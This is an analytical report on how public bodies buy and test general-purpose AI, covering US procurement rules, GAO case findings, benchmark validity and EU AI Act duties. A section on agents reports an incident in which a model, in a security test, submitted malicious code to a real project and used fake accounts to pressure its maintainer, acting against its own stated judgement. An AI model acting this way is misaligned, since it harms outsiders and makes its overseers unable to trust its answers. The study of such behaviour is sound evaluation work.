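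Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that best practice for developers is still new and that their profile does not cover everything a particular sector might need. A buyer can use the profile mainly as a source of questions. Did the developer look for misuses before release? Has it set a level of risk at which it would stop deployment? Does it track important risks that it can't yet measure? A supplier that resells another company's model should be able to pass these questions on, and if it couldn't get answers, the buyer would learn something about the supplier's dependence on that company.

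Agents need more than this. The same Berkeley research centre published a separate profile for them in February 2026. According to PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026), the profile is based on the premise that model-centred approaches cannot adequately address the risks of systems that make decisions independently.

### Products that escape the rules

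The steps in M-25-22 do not apply to some AI. The memorandum takes its definition of an AI system from the Advancing American AI Act, which excludes "any common commercial product within which artificial intelligence is embedded", such as word processors and map navigation systems.

Vought asks agencies to consider whether the product is widely available to the public, as opposed to specialised or customised for the agency, and whether it has substantial purposes apart from AI. A word processor that suggests text and corrects spelling would probably be exempt, but the same kind of software would probably be covered if people used it primarily for its AI functions.

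The exclusion sensibly spares agencies from having lawyers and security experts examine a spellchecker, but it may also let through a general assistant built into an ordinary office suite. An agency could reasonably call the suite exempt because it is widely sold and people use it for letters, spreadsheets and email. The assistant inside could still summarise the same benefit claim as one the agency had bought separately. The second consideration is also hard to apply at the time of purchase, because the agency doesn't yet know whether its staff will use the suite mainly for AI.

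An AI feature can also go unchecked if the buyer doesn't expect it. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) describes how GSA bought software for tracking the maintenance of buildings and equipment, and the supplier included a customer-service chatbot that GSA hadn't asked for. Such specialised software might not qualify for the exemption, but an agency that isn't looking for AI has little reason to begin the steps.

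GSA's draft contract clause on AI safeguards, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), uses the same definition from the Act, so it would presumably exclude the same products.

### What went wrong in 13 federal purchases

For its 2026 review, GAO studied 13 AI purchases by the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs (VA) and by GSA. It examined 44 contracts and agreements from September 2018 to February 2025 and interviewed the officials involved. Staff at these four agencies and the Department of Commerce described six common difficulties: finding technical experts, protecting data and intellectual property, dealing with slow purchasing procedures, defining requirements, testing, and working out the full cost.

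Several problems limit what a buyer can check. Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) officials who were buying a tool to help assess veterans' claims struggled to set criteria for comparing bids because they had too little technical expertise. The Federal Emergency Management Agency wanted AI to help communities plan for disasters. It used an existing contract to meet its deadlines, so it could not require the supplier to test the product after the award. Officials at the National Institute of Standards and Technology said that well-defined, universal tests for AI do not yet exist because the services are so varied and complex. VA leaders said that an ordinary federal contract can take two years to award. By then, an assessment from the start of the process may describe a model that the supplier no longer sells.

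Other checks worked. The Army rejected a proposal for targeting software in combat vehicles that would have cost around $300,000 per vehicle per year in licence fees. Officials on Maven, a military project that analyses images to find potential targets, gave several suppliers small contracts and tested their products before committing to larger contracts. This is also a sensible way to buy a general-purpose system. The buyer still signs a small contract first, but it learns from real use before making a commitment that would be expensive to undo.

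Agencies often failed to write down what they had learned. In January 2023 VA retired a system that searched veterans' survey responses for signs of suicidal thoughts, after deciding that it did not improve enough on existing tools to justify its cost. The officials recorded no lessons, although VA had several other AI purchases related to suicide prevention. FEMA staff discovered that a model for assessing storm and flood damage from the air had trouble telling different types of dwelling apart. They also expected mistakes in regions unlike those in its training images. They told the supplier but did not document this for colleagues, and FEMA kept the supplier on for another 12 months. (It has since retired the system.)

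GAO found that none of the four agencies required its officials to collect such lessons systematically. It recommended that all four do so, and they agreed. Such lessons could help the next buyer more than another benchmark, because a colleague who has used a product for a year may know of faults that the supplier doesn't mention or hasn't noticed.

The 13 cases are not a representative sample, and only two of them, the Air Force's NIPRGPT and GSA's USAi, are clearly general chat services. All the contracts predate M-25-22, so the review cannot show whether the memorandum's steps work, but it suggests that some agencies will find them difficult. GAO's summary of the memorandum lists pre-award testing among the things agencies are "encouraged" to do, although Vought wrote "must".

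### Is "reasonably foreseeable" too vague to guide a buyer?

M-25-22 requires a list of foreseeable uses but does not define which uses count as foreseeable. An official could list only the uses the supplier advertises to get a quick award, or list every task in the agency out of nervousness. After an accident, the harmful use will seem obvious. Drafters of the EU AI Act also had trouble defining what is foreseeable. An early draft, which Barrett and colleagues quoted in 2022, explained "reasonably foreseeable misuse" partly as the result of "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour".

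A buyer can make the phrase much more precise by tying it to what its staff could have looked up at the time. A use belongs on the list if the supplier advertises it, the product has a function for it, a similar organisation has recorded it, or employees already do it with another tool. Each of these leaves dated evidence, so a later reviewer can check the list without relying on hindsight. A few unnecessary entries do little harm, provided the list stays short enough for someone to read.

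In *The Case for Suspending Grok's Federal Deployment*, Branch, of the advocacy group Public Citizen, similarly argues that foreseeability separates accidents from preventable failures. Before Grok produced sexualised images of women and children at scale, more than 30 organisations had written to the White House with concerns about its safety, and Musk himself had said it could be "too compliant to user prompts". Branch concludes that agencies should have acted on what was known, and that approval of an AI system can never be permanent.

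This example concerns a model's general tendency, which is easier to foresee than a new task. But the test of available evidence would also have identified some new tasks. US agencies had already reported, in their lists for 2024, that finding information was a common use of generative AI. A police force could therefore have put background research on its own list well before anyone at West Midlands Police used Copilot to look into a football match. The test would help less with a new kind of agent, because the buyer would have few past customers to learn from.

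## Do tests of a general-purpose model predict its behaviour in later uses?

US agencies must test an AI product before they buy it, as far as practicable. For a general-purpose system, a good test result is useful only if it also holds for the tasks staff later give the system, including tasks nobody had in mind during the test. Wang and colleagues doubt that it does. They address regulators who want developers to test models before release, but buyers rely on much the same tests.

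### Why a fraud tool is easier to test than an assistant

In their account, tests of a general-purpose model lack the clear target, bounded scope and repeatable results that tests of a single-task system have.

A tool trained for one task can be tested on that task. A benefit-fraud tool, for example, learns from old claims with known outcomes, so a tester can use other such claims to count how many frauds it catches and how many honest people it flags. A general-purpose model learns to predict missing words, but buyers want it for other work. Testers therefore pick a broad ability, such as reasoning or understanding language, and write questions meant to represent it, often multiple-choice. A model may answer them all correctly and still miss the one important date in a 60-page housing file.

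The fraud tool also has a narrow scope, because it takes in a claim form and returns a score. A sample of claims of every size from every district will cover nearly all the inputs it will receive. Staff can type anything into an assistant, however, so a council that tests one on letters, summaries and translations learns little about how it will handle a finance officer's later request for a spreadsheet formula.

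Test results can be harder to repeat for a general-purpose assistant than for a tool with one use. Two testers who run the same fraud tool on the same claims, with the same measure of success, should get the same figures. If they test how well an assistant summarises files, they may word the request differently, connect the assistant to different software and disagree about what a good summary contains. Their results could then differ widely, and each could be accurate for one way of using the product.

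Wang and colleagues also argue that even a sound, standardised test of the model alone would miss the concrete harms, because harm depends on both the model and the setting in which people use it. They call the mistake of testing one without the other the "framing trap". For example, an assistant might leave a line about a disability out of its summary of a family's case file. If the caseworker knows the family and reads the whole file, the omission does no harm. But if a temporary worker with 80 files to clear stops a payment because of the summary, the family may not be able to pay its rent. The model would get the same score in both cases if it were tested alone, because it made the same error.

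Tests of single-task systems can mislead too, so the contrast with general-purpose systems is less sharp than it may seem. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) describes a widely used hospital model whose only task was to warn of sepsis. It had done well in its developer's validation, but in use it missed 67 per cent of sepsis cases and raised false alarms for 18 per cent of patients. Because the model had a clear target, any hospital could easily detect the failure by comparing the warnings with its own patient records. A council using a general-purpose assistant would first have to decide what to measure.

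### Do benchmarks measure what they name?

Buyers mostly see test results as benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, and it is usually named after an ability, such as reasoning or safety. It has construct validity if the score is evidence of that ability.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models, selected from 46,114 papers from leading conferences. Twenty-nine experts assessed the papers using a standard set of questions. Fewer than 10 per cent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Most papers defined the ability they were testing, but 47.8 per cent of those definitions were contested, such as that of "harmlessness". Only 53.4 per cent of the papers offered any evidence that their benchmark measured what it was meant to measure (construct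 validity).

Just 16 per cent of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Without these, a buyer comparing products cannot tell whether a two-point lead reflects a better model or luck.

A benchmark can mislead even if it contains no mistakes. One of the team's examples is benchmarks that reuse questions from a mathematics exam taken without a calculator. The examiners chose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a high score would not predict how well a model handles larger, more awkward numbers, such as those in a council's accounts.

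The percentages are approximate, since two experts reviewing the same paper agreed only moderately. The sample also stops at 2024. Newer benchmarks for agents look more like real work but have other problems. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) compared them with standard classifications of human work and skills, and found that they concentrate on areas other than those where most people work and most economic value lies. An audit in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) traced seven recorded failures, or 4.7 per cent, to faults in the tasks, such as search engines that no longer existed and checks designed to keep out robots.

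The scoring rule can also matter. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) examined tests in which agents make software run faster. Under one leaderboard's rule, a few tasks with poor results could account for most of the score, so a buyer could not tell from a low rank alone whether an agent did mediocre work throughout or failed badly on a few tasks.

Tests of ethical qualities such as fairness and privacy often leave out the interaction between users and a model's output, as Wang and colleagues would expect. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What Matters* (a different paper with almost the same title), collected 791 such measures from 257 papers. They found that 57.3 per cent assessed the model, 42.6 per cent its output, and 25.4 per cent the interaction between users and output, with some measures falling into more than one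 group. A supplier who presents a long list of ethics scores may therefore have measured very little of what happens when a caseworker reads the output, though these figures don't prove that most harm arises in that interaction.

### How far do good results carry over?

A more direct way to study transfer is to test the same system on familiar cases and then on new ones. *OWE-Bench* (2026) did this with long engineering tasks. Agents could see some cases while they worked, and the benchmark then graded their solutions on hidden ones. Three of the strongest models scored 48 on the hidden cases, but would have scored 64 if the benchmark had graded them on the visible ones. The agents had predicted a gap of only 5.5 points.

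The size of the gap depended on how the new cases differed from the old ones. In nine tasks, the visible and hidden cases came from the same kind of source, and in five of these the gap was at most 3.1 points. In two other tasks, which required solutions that would work on new machines or in new regions, the agents forecast hidden scores of 75 to 82 but scored 24 to 33. An agent can also fail when the new cases are similar. Asked to turn drawings into computer models, Google's Gemini 4 Argon reproduced the example parts exactly but failed on similar parts it had not seen.

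These agents could adjust their solutions until they fitted the visible cases, which probably made the gap wider than it would be for a model tested on a benchmark it had not been prepared for. But a supplier that tunes its product to do well on a famous benchmark is doing much the same thing.

Results also vary with the kind of work. *OmniStepBench* (2026) tested 42 models on 233 tasks, and the ranking changed from one group of tasks to another. A council that buys the model with the best overall score may therefore get one that is second-rate at the council's own work.

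Mondal and Bhardwaj collected 28 cases from education, healthcare, software and law in which good test results did not lead to usefulness in practice. In some, testers had measured something convenient instead of what mattered. For example, tools that write code scored well on whether the code worked, but nearly 40 per cent of their solutions contained security weaknesses. In other cases, the test was too short to show that people were losing skills, or a good average hid poor results for one group of users. A council could have all three problems with a single assistant. The assistant's summaries might read fluently but omit facts, caseworkers might gradually get worse at reading files, and the assistant might do badly with statements translated from Somali.

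The paper argues for a position, and its cases were chosen to illustrate the problem. A buyer cannot learn from it how often systems with good benchmark results disappoint in use, and some of its cases involve much older systems.

### Does the wording of the request still matter?

For years, one of the main reasons to distrust test results was that trivial changes to a prompt could alter them. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites the best-known example, in which Sclar and colleagues found that small formatting changes shifted the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, a model now several generations old, by up to 76 percentage points.

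Changing the prompt affects recent models much less, at least on questions with one right answer. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) gave eight models 1,037 questions from the US law-school admission test, with no special instructions, with an instruction to act as an expert, and with a strict answer format. The leading models got 97 to 99 per cent right with each prompt. For GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, statistical tests showed that all differences between prompts were smaller than two points. None of the prompts did the damage that a bad prompt could have done, though scores this high left little room for a better prompt to help.

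Results are similar, though less consistent, for tasks that call for judgement. In *Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores* (2025), six models rated 2,780 items for qualities such as originality and rigour, using 58 versions of the prompt. The choice of model usually made more difference than the prompt. Answers to questions about opinions and values are probably the least stable. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026) reviews several studies in which models' answers to survey questions changed with the order of the options, their labels or the wording of the question.

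Much of a council's work falls between questions with one right answer and matters of opinion. An assistant writing a summary, for example, has to judge what to include, and two good caseworkers might disagree about that. The buyer should therefore vary the wording of prompts in its own trial. *EvalSafetyGap* distinguishes repeatability, which is tested by running the same prompt again, from robustness, which is tested by changing the instructions, the order of the items or the earlier conversation. A supplier that has tested only repeatability may truthfully report very consistent results without knowing whether they are robust.

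The software around a model can change test results, as prompt wording can. *OmniStepBench* warns that its results may not carry over to software with different tools or budgets. A buyer choosing an agent should therefore test the whole product it intends to use, since a score for the underlying model is a poor substitute.

### Why agents are harder to predict

An agent works in many steps, so small errors add up. If each step succeeds independently with probability *p* and the agent never repairs a mistake, it completes *n* steps correctly with probability *pⁿ*. An agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time finishes about 61 per cent of 50-step tasks, but at 98 per cent per step it finishes only about 36 per cent. Real agents often notice and fix their errors, so they do better than this. Even so, a difference in accuracy too small to matter in a chat assistant can decide whether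 an agent is useful.

The tester also controls less of what happens when the system is an agent. The tester writes every question in a test of a chat assistant, but an agent's fifth step depends on what it found in the fourth, which might be an angry email, an out-of-date address or a message that a file is locked. No test environment contains everything in a council's systems. An agent can also reach the right result in an unacceptable way and still pass a test that checks only the result.

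An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, allowed researchers to study this last problem. In July 2026, AISI was testing how well Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, could break into a simulated network and retrieve data. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that AISI had deliberately given the model internet access and switched off the usual cyber safeguards. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. According to AISI (2026), no real-world harm resulted.

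Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed that case in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. On a long task, an agent's software periodically replaces the record of earlier work with a summary so that the model can carry on. The team took the summary from just before the attack and made versions of it with up to 16 added pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With each version, they let the model continue the task while another program simulated the internet, and they separately asked it direct questions about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

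With about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds. But when it continued the task, it went on with the attack in every run, even with all 16 additions. The team ran each version 25 times and counted preparations for an attack as well as attempts. The model usually stopped when the summary also contained an explicit instruction not to attack, but it still carried on in three of the 25 runs.

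The model often justified its behaviour with bad arguments. For example, it frequently concluded that the maintainer was a simulated character because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such a file.

Five other models often continued the attack in situations where they answered, when asked, that it would harm real people. When the team asked only whether the maintainer was real, however, only three models, including Mythos 5, showed a clear gap between their answers and their behaviour.

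Many safety tests consist of questions, but a model that answers questions about confidentiality very well may still fail to keep information confidential halfway through a long task. To find out how an agent behaves, a buyer therefore has to observe it carrying out tasks.

Even then, a model can pass a test for more than one reason. The same team ran eight models through 100 simulated security exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8 per cent and GPT-5.5 in none. When GPT-5.5 held back, it mostly cited practical obstacles in its reasoning, such as the difficulty of carrying out the attack, and less often the harm or the rules. With fewer obstacles, it might have attempted the attack in some runs. Models also increasingly notice when they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of good behaviour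 in real use.

All of these experiments used security exercises with safeguards off, and Järviniemi and colleagues say that they have no evidence about other kinds of task. The results therefore don't show that an assistant that books meeting rooms is likely to attack anybody. The more general worry is that a model's actions may differ from its answers, and nobody has shown how often this happens in office work.

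### What a test can settle

Some findings hold whatever the buyer wants the model for. If a model does something dangerous in a test, it will still have that ability when it is used for another purpose. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview, an earlier model, completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in three of ten attempts. The attack would take a person an estimated 20 hours. Even one success would have been enough to show that the model could do it. A council that planned to use such a model only for drafting letters would still have good reason to restrict the model's access to the council's network.

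It is harder to show that a model cannot do something than to show that it can, because a failed attempt may only mean that the testers used the wrong prompt or too few tools. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI reduces this problem by testing under deliberately permissive conditions, such as with some safety filters switched off. At the time of the July incident, it also gave models open internet access as standard in its cyber tests, but Anthropic says it no longer does. If a model fails even under permissive conditions, it is less likely to succeed behind a supplier's filters, though better tools could later enable it to succeed.

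An inconclusive test can still be useful. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers announced in 2025 that new models had set off early warnings, or that they could not rule out further testing revealing a dangerous level of capability, and they added safeguards as a precaution. Wang and colleagues themselves allow for rules based on a model's technical properties when a risk is severe and comes from the technology itself.

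For ordinary work, buyers' best remedy is to test on their own data. The council could take 300 closed benefit files, have experienced caseworkers mark the facts that a summary must contain, and run the assistant with the settings and instructions that staff will use. This test would have most of what Wang and colleagues say tests of general-purpose models lack: a target (the marked facts), a bounded scope (benefit files) and a procedure that another tester could repeat. The *OWE-Bench* results suggest that performance will often carry over quite well to new files of the same kind.

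But the sample has to be large enough. If the assistant makes no serious error in *n* randomly chosen files, its true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. For 300 files, that is about 1 per cent, or up to about 200 faulty summaries a year in a department that produces 20,000. The council can then decide whether it has enough staff to catch that many.

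But the council can run this trial only for a use it has already thought of. The result is weak evidence of how the model would handle child-protection files, and it may no longer apply to benefit files if the rules change or the supplier replaces the model.

Whether tests predict later behaviour depends on the kind of risk. Tests can be trusted on dangerous capabilities, at least when they find one, on general weaknesses such as a tendency to invent facts, and on accuracy in a use that the buyer can name and sample. Wang and colleagues are right to doubt that tests predict unfair decisions, excessive reliance on the output or harm to particular groups, because these depend on who reads the output, how much time they have and what they do next. A buyer could study some of this in a small pilot with real staff, but only in the departments that take part.

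When a buyer tests an agent, bad results deserve more weight than good ones. If the agent oversteps its instructions, the buyer has a strong reason to withhold permissions or choose another product. Good behaviour shows only how the agent acts with the tools and tasks in the trial, so the buyer should be cautious about giving it more of either.

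## How does the EU AI Act treat a system without one fixed purpose?

The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, bases its heaviest duties on what an AI system is for. The Act classes a tool for scoring job applicants as high-risk because of that purpose, however well the tool performs in tests. This approach works reasonably well for a product with one use. But the supplier of a general assistant describes its purpose before the sale, and the buyer's staff choose many of its uses afterwards.

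In July 2026, the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems used in hiring until 2 December 2027. A public body that signs a three-year contract today will still have the product then, so it has reason to work out now who would be responsible for what.

### How the purpose determines the risk class

The Act divides most duties between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name. A deployer uses the system under its own authority. When a public body licenses an assistant from a software company, the company is normally the provider and the public body is the deployer.

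The European Commission publishes the Act online article by article, and *Article 3* contains the definitions. Five of them matter most here.

| Term | Meaning in the Act |
|---|---|
| Intended purpose | The use the provider intends, including its context and conditions, as specified in the instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documentation |
| Reasonably foreseeable misuse | A use outside the intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems |
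| General-purpose AI model | A model with significant generality that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can become part of many other systems |
| General-purpose AI system | A system based on such a model that can serve a variety of purposes, directly or inside other systems |
| Substantial modification | A change after the system's release that the provider did not foresee or plan in its initial assessment, and that affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose the provider assessed |

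Under *Recital 100*, one of the explanatory notes at the front of the Act, a system built on a general-purpose model is a general-purpose system only if it can itself serve a variety of purposes. A chatbot that can answer only questions about parking permits would fall outside the definition, even if the model behind it could also write poetry.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two ways an AI system can be classed as high-risk. It may be a product, or the safety component of a product, that already needs an independent safety check under EU law, as many medical devices do. Or its intended purpose may match a use listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers areas such as education, employment, public benefits and policing. The employment entry includes filtering job applications and evaluating candidates.

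*Article 6* exempts listed systems from the high-risk category if they pose no significant risk, for example because they only do a preparatory task or improve work that a person has already finished. A provider that relies on an exemption must document its reasons. But a listed system is always high-risk if it profiles people, which means automatically processing personal data to evaluate someone's characteristics, such as their likely performance at work. Software that ranks job applicants almost certainly does this.

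Having a manager make the final choice does not change a system's risk class either. The law firm Arthur Cox explains that the draft guidelines treat human oversight as a duty for high-risk systems, not as a way to avoid that classification. An EU assessor can therefore classify a hiring tool without judging how far managers rely on its advice, whereas a US agency applying the high-impact test must judge this.

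The Commission must review the list of high-risk uses every year and can add to it, so a low-risk use of an assistant could become high-risk even if neither the supplier nor the buyer changes anything.

### A personnel team finds a new use

Suppose a city authority in an EU country licenses a general assistant so that staff can draft letters, summarise reports and look things up. A year later, a personnel team pastes in 400 applications for one post and asks for a ranked shortlist. The software has not changed, but once the high-risk rules apply, someone may be responsible for it as the provider of a high-risk system. Who that is depends largely on what the supplier published.

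| What the supplier's materials say about use | Class before the team's new use | Likely provider of the ranking system | Help the supplier owes the authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable for almost any work, with no consistent exclusions | High-risk, under the draft guidelines | The supplier | The instructions and information that come with any high-risk system |
| The terms forbid hiring uses, but the advertising promotes them | High-risk, under the draft guidelines | The supplier, which may dispute it | The same, if the supplier accepts its role |
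| Only drafting and research, with no ban on converting the system | Not high-risk | The authority | Documentation, known faults and access for testing |
| A clear exclusion of high-risk uses throughout | Not high-risk | The authority | None under the Act's duty to cooperate |

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the think tank CERRE, notes that the intended purpose and risk class of general-purpose systems and agents can be harder to identify. It advises organisations to anticipate which changes would bring new duties. The city authority would find that difficult, because its personnel team may not realise that a new request to the assistant counts as a change.

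### Does an exclusion in the terms settle the purpose?

Before the Commission published its draft, it was unclear whether a system would count as high-risk if its supplier merely allowed customers to put it to high-risk uses. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's 'Intended Purpose' Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden* sets out an argument for each answer. Dessislava Savova of the law firm Clifford Chance thought suppliers could argue that failing to prevent a use is different from designing a system for it. On that view, most of the responsibility would pass to the organisation that chose the use.

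Regulators might reply that a supplier whose acceptable-use policy allows a high-risk use has knowingly made that use part of the product. They could also point to the Act's rules on supervision, which specifically cover general-purpose systems that can serve at least one high-risk purpose. To avoid the risk, some suppliers banned such uses in their licence terms.

The draft guidelines of May 2026 favour the regulators. Under them, if a supplier presents its system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the intended purpose includes those uses, particularly where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Excluding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the supplier's examples or product positioning promote it. Any limits must be clear, concrete and consistent across all the supplier's materials.

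The Act's wording supports the Commission's position on marketing. The definition of intended purpose covers sales materials and statements as well as the instructions for use, so a supplier can hardly advertise an assistant for recruitment and then rule out that use in its terms.

The argument from foreseeability is weaker. The Act defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside the intended purpose, so a supplier may foresee a use without intending it. Legislators can also write a foreseeability test when they want one. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act to ban AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without consent. The ban covers systems intended to produce such images, as well as systems with inadequate safeguards where such images are a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome. Legislators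 did not add a similar test to the definition of intended purpose.

Even so, the Commission's reading seems fair for suppliers that exclude nothing. A company that sells an assistant for every kind of office work has little ground to complain when a customer uses it for hiring. The case is harder when a supplier excludes a use for only some customers. CEE Legal Matters imagines a supplier that bans CV screening for everyone except a few valuable clients. The product might then be high-risk for all customers, or the clients' version might count as a separate system with its own purpose. The second answer is more proportionate, but the general principles in the draft do not address the case.

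The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. According to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026), the Commission planned to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026. The supplier classifies its own product until a court or an authority rules otherwise.

A broad exclusion may keep an assistant out of the high-risk class and make it cheaper, but the buyer then cannot safely use it for the excluded work. Savova observed that the most advanced buyers already examine acceptable-use policies when they negotiate licences. Before signing, the city authority could compare the supplier's policy with its own list of foreseeable uses. If that list includes recruitment and the policy bans it, the authority needs either a different product for its personnel team or a reliable way to stop the team using this one.

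### When the buyer becomes the provider

Under Article 25, a deployer takes on the provider's duties if it changes a system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk. The original supplier is then no longer the provider of that particular system. The article explicitly includes general-purpose systems.

It is unclear what counts as changing the purpose. The provider defines the intended purpose in its documents, and a personnel team doesn't change those documents by typing a new request. The team's use also fits the definition of reasonably foreseeable misuse fairly well. If it is only misuse, the assistant stays outside the high-risk class, and applicants lose most of the protection they would have had if the authority had bought a hiring tool. If it is a change of purpose, a single employee who uses the assistant on CVs could make the authority the legal equivalent of a manufacturer.

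In CEE Legal Matters, Barry Scannell of the law firm William Fry called this a "massive time bomb" because an organisation might not know it had become a provider. It could find out when a rejected applicant asked for their personal data and learned that an AI system had ranked them.

A sensible dividing line would be whether the organisation had adopted the use. If managers know that the team uses the assistant to rank applicants and let this continue, the authority has in effect given the system a new purpose. A recruiter who tries this once, against clear instructions, has misused the system. But the Act does not draw this line, and in May 2026 the Commission was still preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

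As the provider, the authority would need a risk management system, suitable data, technical documentation, logs, human oversight and evidence of accuracy and security. A private company that fails to meet these duties risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Each EU country decides to what extent its public bodies can be fined.

The authority could not produce much of the documentation alone, since it knows very little about how the supplier trained the model. Article 25 therefore requires the original provider to cooperate. The 2026 amendments specify that cooperation includes providing sufficient technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. They also make refusal punishable by a fine.

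But this duty does not apply if the supplier has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. The authority would then have to meet a provider's duties without most of the information it needed. Another paragraph requires the provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its components to agree in writing on the information and access the provider needs. That paragraph has no such exception, but a supplier that has forbidden the high-risk use is unlikely to sign an agreement to support it.

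The authority would probably stop the ranking, or buy a hiring tool from a supplier that accepts the provider's role. Article 25 may therefore deter high-risk uses of general assistants more often than it makes them safer, if managers know about those uses.

### The assessment before first use

Public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and certain lenders and insurers must assess the effects on fundamental rights before they deploy most of the high-risk systems in Annex III. For the ranking of applicants, *Article 27* would require the authority to describe:

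- the recruitment process in which it will use the system, in line with the intended purpose
- how long and how often it will use the system
- the groups of people likely to be affected, such as older or disabled applicants
- the specific risks of harm to them, taking account of the provider's information
- how staff will oversee the system, following the instructions for use
- what it will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain.

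It must then send the results to the national authority that supervises AI products. The 2026 amendments let it refer to relevant parts of an existing data protection assessment instead of repeating them.

This list fits a hiring tool well. An assessor could also complete it for the general assistant, but only after the team had named the new use. If the authority had become the provider, it would also have to write the instructions and risk information that its assessment was supposed to draw on.

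The duty applies to the first use of the system. In similar cases, the authority may rely on an earlier assessment or one by the provider, so a team that later ranks candidates for internal promotion might reuse the assessment done for external applicants. During use, the authority must update the information if it considers that one of the six elements has changed or is out of date. Article 27 sets no interval for checking and does not require a check when the supplier updates the system, so an authority that never looks for changes may never conclude that an update is due.

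The assessment must come before deployment, which can be long after purchase. *Challenges in AI Public Procurement* argues that buyers should also use it to shape earlier stages, including the specifications, the bid criteria and the contract. A public body that knows it wants a hiring tool can do this, but one that buys an assistant for drafting letters has no duty under Article 27 to do an assessment.

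*Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* argues that Article 27 sets a minimum and that member states can require public bodies to scrutinise systems more rigorously before deploying them. The Act fully harmonises providers' duties, so on this view governments have more room to tighten the rules for public bodies than for providers. A country could, for example, require public bodies to record every new use of an assistant that might affect someone's rights.

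### When a change requires a new conformity assessment

A conformity assessment is the process of showing that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. Under *Article 43*, providers of hiring tools assess their own systems without an outside body. The Commission can require outside assessments later.

A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, even if only the current deployer will go on using it. Suppose the supplier had sold its assistant as a high-risk system for recruitment and then replaced the model. The replacement would be a substantial modification only if the supplier had not planned for it in the first assessment and it affected compliance or changed the system's purpose. A new model that misread foreign qualifications more often, for example, could affect compliance with the accuracy requirement.

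*Recital 128* is slightly broader, because it covers changes that "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system or software architecture. It also treats a system whose purpose has changed as a new system.

Under Article 43, the provider of a system that continues to learn after its release can describe the expected changes in the technical documentation and cover them in the first assessment. Those changes then do not count as substantial modifications. This suits a fraud tool that adjusts its scores as new cases arrive. A general assistant usually changes when its supplier replaces one finished model with another, which is not continued learning in the same sense.

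A supplier might still rely on the definition of substantial modification, which excludes any change "foreseen or planned" in the initial assessment. The supplier could specify in advance the tests every new model must pass before release. That would be reasonable, though nobody can assess in 2026 how a model finished in 2028 will behave. But if authorities accepted just a statement that the supplier will replace its models from time to time, the rule would have little effect on general-purpose products.

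The buyer can also make a substantial modification. If an administrator connected a high-risk assistant to the authority's email so that it could send rejections without review, the change might undermine the human oversight covered by the original assessment. If it did, the authority would become the provider under Article 25.

None of this applies to an assistant outside the high-risk class. It never had a conformity assessment, so a new model or new tools cannot require a repeat. Even a large change in its abilities does not bring it under the high-risk rules, but a change of purpose does. CERRE points out that systems can move between risk classes as technology and context change, but for most office assistants only the context will matter.

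### What model providers must do, and for whom

The Act has separate rules for the companies that make general-purpose models. These have applied since August 2025 and do not depend on an intended use. Every such company must prepare technical documentation, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of its training content, with some relief for open-source models. Companies whose models present systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm that could spread from the most capable models, must also evaluate them, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. (The Act identifies these models partly by the computing power used in training.)

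According to the law firm CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, the maker of the model and the provider of the system may be different companies, each with its own duties, and this affects what a buyer receives. Annex XII describes the information that model makers must give to companies that build the model into their own systems, according to the list of annexes published by the EU's workplace safety agency, EU-OSHA (2024). This includes the tasks the model is meant for, its acceptable-use policy, its technical limits on input, and the type and origin of its training data.

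The city authority would be entitled to this information if it bought access to a model and built its own assistant. If it licenses a finished assistant, it is only a deployer, and the information goes to the company that built the assistant. The authority can read the public summary of the training content, but it can learn almost nothing from it about whether the assistant ranks applicants fairly. Buyers who want more information have to negotiate for it.

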